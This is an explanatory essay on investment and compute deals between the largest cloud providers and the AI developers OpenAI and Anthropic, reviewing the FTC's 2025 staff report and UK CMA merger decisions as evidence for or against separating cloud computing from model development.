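# Cloud and AI lab partnerships as evidence for separating cloud computing from model development

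## The deals and what separation would mean

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage over the internet. Its customers pay for what they use and don't have to build their own data centres. The three largest providers are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). All three also train large AI models and have invested in one or both of the best-known independent model developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on their investors' clouds.

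Some scholars and campaigners see these ties as a reason for vertical separation, a rule that bars one company from operating at two linked stages of supply. Here the stages are cloud computing and model development. They are linked by compute, the chips and data centre capacity that developers use to train and run models.

### Why developers rent their compute

Developers train a large model by splitting an enormous calculation across many specialised chips that constantly exchange results. The chips need fast networks between them, buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, gives some figures on the cost. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. In April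 of that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of training a current model at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

Spending has since grown to match. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and another $2.4 billion on answering customers' requests.

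Some chips are also tied to a cloud. Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium, Google makes Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Microsoft makes Maia chips. In January 2025 none of the three sold these chips outright, so developers had to rent them from the company that designed them. This restriction has since eased a little. Anthropic now leases equipment for TPU-based computing from the chip company Broadcom, at about $161.2 billion over five years, according to 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese business news report on Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity from SpaceX's AI arm (up to $120.5 billion by 2029) and from two smaller specialists, Nscale and Lambda. A developer with enough money can therefore find compute outside the three big clouds, but a start-up would struggle to afford it.

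Developers also need the cloud providers to help sell their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a service (Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry, respectively) through which business customers can use models from several developers on their existing cloud account. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to the company's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The cloud provider keeps a fee on each sale.

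### What a separation rule could forbid

People who call for separation can have quite different prohibitions in mind.

One form of separation would ban companies that run large clouds from training frontier models (the most advanced ones) themselves. Google would have to choose between Google Cloud and its Gemini models, and Amazon between AWS and its Nova models. This is vertical separation in the plainest sense, but on its own it would still let Amazon own part of Anthropic.

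A ban on equity in outside developers would let Google keep Gemini but force it to sell its Anthropic shares. Its drafters would have to decide what counts as equity, which would be difficult because the deals take several forms. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt, that it may later convert into shares.

The rule could instead ban exclusive contracts, which would leave ownership unchanged. Such contracts stop a developer from buying compute from a rival cloud or from selling its models through one. Microsoft once had both kinds of exclusivity with OpenAI and gave them up fifteen months apart, so the two are worth distinguishing.

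### The three original deals

The FTC opened its inquiry into three partnerships in January 2024. It had the power to demand internal documents from the companies, but the sums in its report come from public sources and are as of January 2025. Committed spend, in the last column, is the amount of cloud services a developer has contractually promised to buy from its investor.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported committed spend |
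|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The figures are approximate. Microsoft itself stated $13 billion of its total, and the other $750 million comes from press reports of an October 2024 funding round. Google's total combines an early investment of $550 million with a promise of up to $2 billion more. Amazon invested its $8 billion in two equal parts, and the $4 billion of committed spending excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for the second.

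In the first half of the Amazon deal, Amazon pays Anthropic $4 billion and receives a financial claim on the company. Anthropic trains its models on AWS servers and has promised to spend at least $4 billion with AWS. By the time Anthropic has met that commitment, Amazon has received as much as it originally invested, recorded as cloud revenue, and still holds its claim. The claim's real cost to Amazon is the cost of the chips, electricity, buildings and staff needed to provide the service. FTC staff call this circular spending and observe that, to a significant extent, the cloud provider is investing by supplying computing.

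Amazon's exposure is smaller than a headline of "$4 billion invested" suggests, but the stake still costs it money. AWS has to cover its own expenses out of what Anthropic pays it, and it cannot rent out servers that Anthropic is using.

The deals involved more than money. Press reports described both Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting. Microsoft had a right to a portion of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. It had also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. By Microsoft's account, this was the largest supercomputer built in a public cloud as of 2020.

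### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The Microsoft partnership is the oldest of the three, and the two companies have rewritten it the most. It began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft reaffirmed this in January 2023: "Azure will power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services." (An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model.) SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity only from 2023, but OpenAI had explicitly announced it in 2019.

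Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the exclusive supply clause in January 2025, so OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere. But it could not yet offer its API through any cloud provider except Microsoft, which also kept an exclusive licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models.

The next revision came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. SiliconANGLE reported that the revision removed the intellectual property behind OpenAI's planned consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence. That same year, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, about eighteen times Microsoft's known investment as of January 2025. Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive supplier but ended the year with a far larger order.

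On 27 April 2026 the two companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) set them out in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published the same text:

- OpenAI may serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products still come to Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft is unable to provide what a product needs and chooses not to.
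- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap. The companies did not publish either number. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, gives the share as 20 per cent.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

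According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it no longer owes OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells them. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a breakthrough at OpenAI would not end them early.

Microsoft keeps its equity. The companies call it "a major shareholder" in the April announcement but give no percentage. Microsoft has meanwhile begun to rely less on its partner. Earlier that month, it released its own models for generating images and transcribing speech.

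### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

Two months before that amendment, OpenAI had already taken on Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, as an investor. In *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said on 27 February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion initially and the other $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met". The companies did not name the conditions.

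Here too, money flows in both directions. The new agreement added $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's existing contract to buy $38 billion of AWS services over several years. As part of this, OpenAI committed to use data centre capacity built on Trainium chips that will draw up to about two gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, OpenAI's purchases will come to a little under three times the investment.

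The agreement also makes AWS the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which organisations build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI can presumably still sell Frontier directly, but Azure and Google Cloud cannot resell it. Amazon and OpenAI are also building a service on Bedrock that lets AI agents keep their context and memory between tasks. OpenAI will develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing products, for use alongside Nova.

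It is not obvious how all this fits with the April amendment. OpenAI has promised Microsoft to ship its products first on Azure, and has promised Amazon that no other cloud will distribute Frontier. The companies did not explain in either announcement how these promises fit together. The explanation may well be in the full contracts, which are not public.

### Anthropic and its three clouds

Anthropic has never been tied to one cloud the way OpenAI was. It took money from both Amazon and Google early on and has since added Microsoft.

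Amazon has the closest relationship. When it invested its second $4 billion in November 2024, AWS became Anthropic's "primary training partner" as well as its primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own chips for future models. On 20 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement for up to five gigawatts of Amazon capacity, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of the year. It was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. In its own announcement, Amazon said Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The balance between investment and spending has shifted a long way since the first deal. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic will need at least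 $75 billion from customers or other investors to cover its AWS spending.

Anthropic's deals with Google have mainly been for TPUs. It secured more of them in October 2025, and on 6 April 2026 it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of the next generation, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Converge Digest, a trade publication, estimates the new contract at about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of more than one gigawatt planned for 2026. Anthropic repeated in the announcement that Amazon was still its primary cloud provider and training partner, and described Claude as the only frontier model on sale at all three of the largest clouds. Three weeks later, OpenAI won the right to sell its models on all three as well.

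Microsoft's deal with Anthropic came last. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to $30 billion of Azure services, according to a table of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Better figures became available in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its obligations to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A press release can feature a maximum ("up to $20 billion"), but Anthropic had to state the minimum it owes in the filing, where securities law makes a company liable for false statements. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a newsletter piece on the 2 November version, reported that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these sums whether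 or not it uses the capacity. The Google figure was about $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier, and the Microsoft figure is about 50% higher than the one from November 2025.

Anthropic has few ways to get out of these contracts. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Under the Microsoft contract, it may also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for across all compute and infrastructure. That larger total does not include further TPU purchases planned for 2028 to 2031, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion.

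Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Alongside the public offering, the company sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private placement to seven companies, including Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion of it. As of December 2026, the published terms between the three clouds and the two developers are as follows.

| Partnership | Investment | Committed spend | Special position of the cloud provider |
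|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion by January 2025 | $250 billion, agreed in 2025 | OpenAI products ship first on Azure, with an exception; non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Amazon–OpenAI | $15 billion, plus $35 billion on conditions | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | Exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier |
| Amazon–Anthropic | About $18 billion, for a 14.6 per cent stake | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Primary cloud provider and training partner |
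| Google–Anthropic | About $33 billion, for a 13.4 per cent stake | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | None announced |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares from the private placement | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | None announced |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic would grow to 23.6 per cent if it converted all its notes, Lichtenberg reported. But Amazon may convert them only while its holding stays at or below 12 per cent, a limit it chose not to waive for the share sale.

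Amazon's and Google's stakes give them no say in how Anthropic runs its business. They hold Class N stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having no voting rights except where the law requires them. The shares generally become ordinary voting stock if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

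## What the FTC found in the companies' documents

The companies disclosed little in their announcements and securities filings about why the cloud providers wanted these deals or what they learned from their partners. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC compel companies to hand over documents and answer written questions without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the agency used this power to send orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies responded through September 2024, and staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published their report on 17 January 2025.

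The FTC asked for the contracts, the strategic reasons behind them, and how far each company could influence its partner's products, prices and hiring. It also asked for senior managers' papers on exclusivity, on the deal's effect on competition, and on the cloud providers' willingness to supply other companies. Many of these papers were meant for colleagues rather than a regulator, so they are good evidence of what a company wanted from a deal, but weaker evidence of how the deal affected others.

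The FTC has to protect trade secrets, so staff removed many names and figures. They often write that "at least one" partnership contains a term. The study covered only three partnerships, so this could mean one, two or all three. Readers usually can't tell whether a term belonged to Microsoft and OpenAI, whose contract was exclusive at the time, or to one of Anthropic's looser arrangements. That also makes it hard to check whether the companies have since dropped the term.

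### Influence and money

At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff think these rights could give cloud providers influence over developers, but found that the companies had used them to differing extents. Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years. In some documents, companies recognised that a cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, though in others they were less enthusiastic about the idea.

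Parity terms restricted the developers more directly. One cloud provider's "core ask" was to have new models and updates at the same time, and it also sought equal features, prices and marketing. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those in its own API. It could not release a new model itself before its partner's cloud had it, or draw customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there.

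A developer bound by a parity term can still sell through a rival cloud, but it cannot use its best models to win customers away from its investor's cloud. A ban on exclusive contracts might therefore leave parity terms in place unless it also covered them.

Staff also found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and the committed spend as linked, although one cloud provider had said publicly that they were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. One cloud provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another document described the risk of building so much capacity for a single customer as limited, because the cloud provider could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

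Some of the partners received much larger discounts on compute than certain publicly advertised ones. Google already advertised about 56 per cent off some services using GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used AI chips) for customers who committed for three years. But FTC staff did not collect the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private, so they could not say whether a rival developer of the same size would have paid more than the partners did, which someone alleging unfair treatment would need to know.

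### Technology, engineers and data

All three cloud providers were building their own models while they invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. One described its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn about frontier models until its own models could compete. An internal paper warned that a cloud provider waiting for its own models to mature might miss the chance to develop important intellectual property. The paper said the provider could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models by working with a partner.

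At least one cloud provider saw its partnership as an alternative to developing its own models. Its executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. When a cloud provider gives up its own development, customers have fewer developers to choose from. This is a different competition problem from the risk that a provider might learn from its partner and become a stronger rival to it. Banning cloud providers from training models would not solve the problem of fewer developers, because the ban would also remove the provider as a competitor.

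Several partnerships gave the cloud provider access to core technology, in some cases with rights to test it or use it commercially. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself. One company's internal documents mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

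Employees also carried technical knowledge between partner companies. At least one partnership provided for employees to join teams at the other company, where they might spend most of their working time. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. In return, the developers met regularly with the cloud providers' engineers, who helped fix technical problems that were holding up the developers' work.

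Cloud providers already know how much their own customers spend on a partner's models, because they bill those customers. Through its partnership, at least one provider also had access to customer counts for its partner's own API and received weekly revenue trends. In at least one case, the contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance information, which one company in the study called "very sensitive". Partnerships also gave cloud providers advance knowledge of what equipment developers would need. According to a blog post on the study by the FTC's technology office, one provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure.

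At least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, expecting this to speed up its development. Training on another model's outputs can be a relatively cheap way to reproduce some of its abilities, so this is the clearest example in the FTC staff report of a cloud provider using a partnership to build a possible competitor. Staff do not report whether the company carried out the plan or how the developer felt about it.

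At least one developer also sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products. The companies worked together on chips, and a participant in one partnership estimated that joint design had given the cloud provider better performance for the price. At least one cloud provider wanted to make sure that a major developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### Three areas to watch

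Staff identified three ways the partnerships might affect competition, which they called "areas to watch" and hedged heavily. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs found the three areas largely consistent with the concerns of the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

**Access to compute and talent.** One concern is foreclosure, in which a supplier refuses to serve firms that compete with it or its partner, or gives them worse service. A cloud provider with a stake in a developer gains when that developer does well, and it also supplies compute that other developers need, so it may have a reason to favour its partner.

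The documents show a shortage of GPUs. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups who need bursts of GPU capacity". These startups wanted chips to train or adapt a model but couldn't commit to a long contract. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding.

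In the published passages, neither cloud provider mentions turning away a start-up because it competed with a partner. The notes are consistent with foreclosure, but a chip shortage would explain them just as well, because a company short of chips would tend to prefer customers who sign up for years, even if it owned no part of them. FTC staff did not know whether one provider's ability to serve start-ups had changed since 2023. In 2024, Microsoft and Amazon both told investors that they still had less AI capacity than customers wanted.

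Smaller clouds need big customers to expand, so they could also suffer if exclusive terms or large spending commitments kept OpenAI and Anthropic from buying elsewhere. This concern looks weaker now that Anthropic has signed large contracts outside the three main clouds.

The report has less evidence on talent. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. But the report's main examples of senior people changing employers come from other deals, in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the chief executives of the start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively.

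The partnerships may raise developers' switching costs. A developer that has promised to spend a fixed sum with one cloud provider has less money and less reason to use another. Anthropic's first commitment to Amazon, for example, reportedly ran for five years. FTC staff were unsure whether developers could have gotten the same money and compute without accepting the other terms. Cloud providers may also charge "egress fees" to customers who move their data out, and AI developers have a lot of data.

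Changing chips is also a technical problem. Nvidia's widely used CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's, so a developer that moves from one to the other has to rewrite the software that interacts directly with the chips.

Staff used OpenAI's switch to Azure to show how long a move can take. Microsoft announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would move its services there. In December 2020, someone changed the public code for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and labelled the change "move to azure". Staff inferred that the migration was still under way 17 months after the announcement, which would make 17 months a minimum. But one label is slim evidence, and it doesn't show how much work was left or whether OpenAI was in a hurry to finish.

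Both developers now rent from several cloud providers despite the switching costs, but they have far more money to spend on moving than a start-up has.

FTC staff worried that cloud providers could use sensitive information from their partners to improve competing products. One cloud provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it. It is less clear whether the information reached the people building those products. In its blog post, the FTC listed as an open question how the cloud providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI development teams.

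Cloud providers can get some of this information without a partnership. Through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft's equivalent, they can see how much their customers use each developer's models, including those of developers they have never invested in. Microsoft alone offered nearly 1,700 models in May 2024. At least one cloud provider tracked how often customers chose its own models over other companies' and used the results in business decisions. Making Amazon or Google sell its Anthropic shares would not remove this advantage, which comes from running the marketplace while also selling models in it. Of the rules campaigners might choose, a ban on cloud providers developing models would address it most directly.

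### The limits of the study

FTC staff used the orders to collect evidence only from the five companies in the deals. Outsiders had raised concerns about the partnerships at FTC events in 2023 and 2024, but staff did not collect documents for the study from rival cloud providers or from start-ups that had struggled to get compute. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether a contract term that helped one company hurt another.

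Staff also did not define a market. In a competition case, defining a market means working out which products customers treat as substitutes, so that an authority can judge how much power a company has over its customers. The report uses "market" only in its everyday sense. It contains no formal legal or economic analysis, and staff made no finding that the partnerships had harmed anyone or broken the law. They considered an analysis of the effects on competition beyond the report's scope.

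The FTC staff report does not recommend a remedy, whether vertical separation or a milder measure such as limits on exclusivity or on sharing a partner's data. Staff wrote that a fuller analysis could use traditional antitrust tools, and repeated earlier FTC guidance that partnerships can sometimes be preferable to mergers.

FTC staff found contract terms and business plans that the public had not known about. They found no violations, but they had not set out to assess whether there were any. Critics could therefore dismiss the inquiry, and Steidler wrote in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the agency had "found nothing".

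### What the commissioners made of it

The five commissioners voted unanimously to let staff publish the report, but they disagreed about what it meant. Lina Khan, then the chair, gave the strongest reading. She said in the FTC's press release that it showed how such partnerships can tie developers to one supplier, "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose confidential information in ways that make competition less fair. The documents are good evidence of the flow of sensitive information. Khan's claim about start-ups went further than the staff, who had evidence of a shortage but had not established that the partnerships caused it.

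Andrew Ferguson, who took over as chair soon afterwards, voted for publication because he thought Congress and the public deserved to understand the deals. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the company documents had added "valuable insights", but dissented from the section on areas to watch, which he called speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

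Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not control AI developers to protect that dominance. He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle AI or drive its development abroad.

Melissa Holyoak and Ferguson joined each other's statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the report for its more detailed picture of the deals and said it left "no doubt" about the cloud providers' significant role in shaping AI markets. She rejected the same section that Ferguson did. She suggested that future work instead examine whether contracts between cloud providers and developers might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

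Neither dissent challenged the report's account of the contract terms, so someone arguing for separation can cite that account without relying on one side of the commission. The predictions about competition did not have the same support.

### What the FTC has done since

When the study began, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter warned that studying a market was no substitute for enforcement (Fortune, 2024). She criticised the companies for structuring their deals to avoid the US law that requires companies to report certain large mergers to the authorities. Microsoft had not reported its OpenAI investment, arguing that it did not amount to control.

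The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft before the staff report came out. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) described an inquiry covering cloud computing and software licensing, among other businesses. Late that year, the agency sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. The agency requested information from as far back as 2016, including what it cost to train AI models and how the company struggled to find enough computing power for its customers.

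The investigation continued under Ferguson. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported that about a third of the FTC's questions concerned AI. The FTC wanted to know whether profits from Microsoft's other businesses gave it an advantage over other AI companies. It was also examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, and whether the two companies had structured their deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation.

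The cut in funding raises the same issue as the "double-spend" remark in the staff report, although staff did not name the company whose executives made the remark. Microsoft has since released its own models, so any loss of competition may have been partly temporary.

In early 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The 6(b) study had lacked evidence from companies outside the deals, but the new questions were mostly about other practices. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft made it harder to use Windows and Office on rival clouds, and whether it bundled AI and security software into those products. If the agency proved such a case, it could try to make Microsoft change its licences and stop the bundling, but Microsoft could comply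 and still run both Azure and an AI business.

The FTC had made no final decision by February, and its investigation was still going in June, when Network World (2026) summarised new details from The Verge. Feiner's original article, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, suggested that Microsoft, which had long avoided the lawsuits facing other technology giants, might soon face one too.

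The FTC has also looked into OpenAI and Anthropic for other reasons. In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on an investigation that also covered METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In October, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the FTC was seeking the two developers' records on safety incidents.

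## What the UK and EU reviews decided

Merger authorities can block a deal or allow it only on conditions, which the FTC could not do through a 6(b) study. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the UK's CMA decided five cases in which Microsoft, Amazon or Google had invested in an AI developer or hired its staff. It blocked none of them, but in four of the five it did not assess whether the deal harmed competition, because it found that it lacked the power to review the deal.

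### The UK test

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must find a relevant merger situation before it can assess a deal's effects. This has three parts:

- Two businesses, which the Act calls enterprises, must come under common ownership or control.
- The deal must be large enough in the UK. In the 2024 cases, this meant that the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied or bought at least 25 per cent of some kind of product or service and the deal added to that share.
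- The CMA must act within four months of the deal being completed or becoming public, whichever is later, though it can sometimes extend the deadline.

The CMA only then considers whether the deal has substantially lessened competition or can be expected to. All five decisions came from the first phase of review, in which the CMA looks for a realistic prospect of such harm. If it finds one, it can refer the deal for an in-depth second phase.

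The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. A company with material influence, the lowest level, can sway another company's policy (its strategy and how it behaves in the market), for example by vetoing proposals. A company with de facto control can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. Legal control means owning a controlling interest. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a move from one level to the next counts as a new merger, which the CMA may review. There is no "bright line" between the two lower levels, so the CMA looks at the whole relationship, including shareholders' votes, board seats, supply contracts and dependence on the investor's money.

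### Microsoft and OpenAI

A boardroom crisis at OpenAI prompted the CMA to look into this partnership. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to join him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and four days later OpenAI announced Altman's return. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it, and it invited comments on 8 December. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry started on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. Officials did the substantive work in the fifteen months before that, questioning both companies and reading their internal documents.

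The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation, but the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed. Officials had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its $10 billion investment. They again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new contracts did not change that.

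That left the question of whether Microsoft had since acquired de facto control. The CMA examined three possible sources of it.

**Investment and governance.** Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. In practice, though, internal documents showed regular contact between senior managers, and cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. However, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, and it obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. Its board also grew from four members to ten, most of them independent.

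The CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced the events around Altman's dismissal and return, but had not driven them. OpenAI's board told Microsoft about the dismissal less than an hour before announcing it. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also pressed the board. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board through Altman and did not have the decisive say.

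Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute gave it "a means to exert significant pressure". The CMA found that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could get elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed the Stargate Project, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The CMA thought that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence, but that OpenAI now relied on Microsoft less.

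**Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contracts restricted how OpenAI could sell it. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and that company apparently built its product with OpenAI's ordinary API. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said targeted Microsoft's business customers.

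The CMA found "a high degree of material influence" but not the ability to determine OpenAI's policy. It therefore lacked jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form".

Microsoft announced the looser compute terms six weeks before the CMA's decision, and the CMA said it had given them particular weight. It did not say what it would have decided under the old terms. Microsoft may have changed the contract because OpenAI's demand for compute was growing quickly, rather than to satisfy the regulator. Still, the case suggests that exclusive supply can bring a cloud provider with no voting majority or board seat closer to control of a developer.

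Much of the supporting evidence is missing from the published decision. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. It later told the CMA about Microsoft's position in "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA removed the list of inputs and most of the examples at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot check most of its assessment.

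The CMA said that if it had found de facto control, it would have worried that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival clouds and from makers of competing office software. It would also have worried about competition between clouds, because OpenAI buys so much compute that its choice of supplier could affect it. The first concern depends partly on how much cloud customers care about access to a particular model. In January 2025, in a separate investigation of the cloud market, the CMA had provisionally found that such access was not yet a strong reason for choosing a cloud, and that its future importance was uncertain.

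None of these concerns got a full assessment. The CMA warned that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership.

### When a compute contract gives influence

The CMA had explained its approach to compute contracts a year earlier, in a much smaller case. Microsoft had invested €15 million in Mistral, a French developer, through bonds that would convert into a stake of less than 1 per cent. Mistral had also promised to use Azure and to offer its main commercial models there. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA's test is whether a compute contract makes a developer so dependent on its supplier that the supplier can materially influence its commercial policy. An exclusive contract might do this, as might terms restricting how the developer uses its own intellectual property. The CMA found no material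 influence because Azure was to provide only a modest share of Mistral's compute and Mistral also sold its models through other companies.

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the test so vague and broad that almost any large technology company's investment in a developer could fall under suspicion. The criticism is fair with respect to predictability, because the CMA gave no figure for how much dependence is too much. But a fixed shareholding threshold would have missed the kind of leverage Microsoft got from supplying OpenAI.

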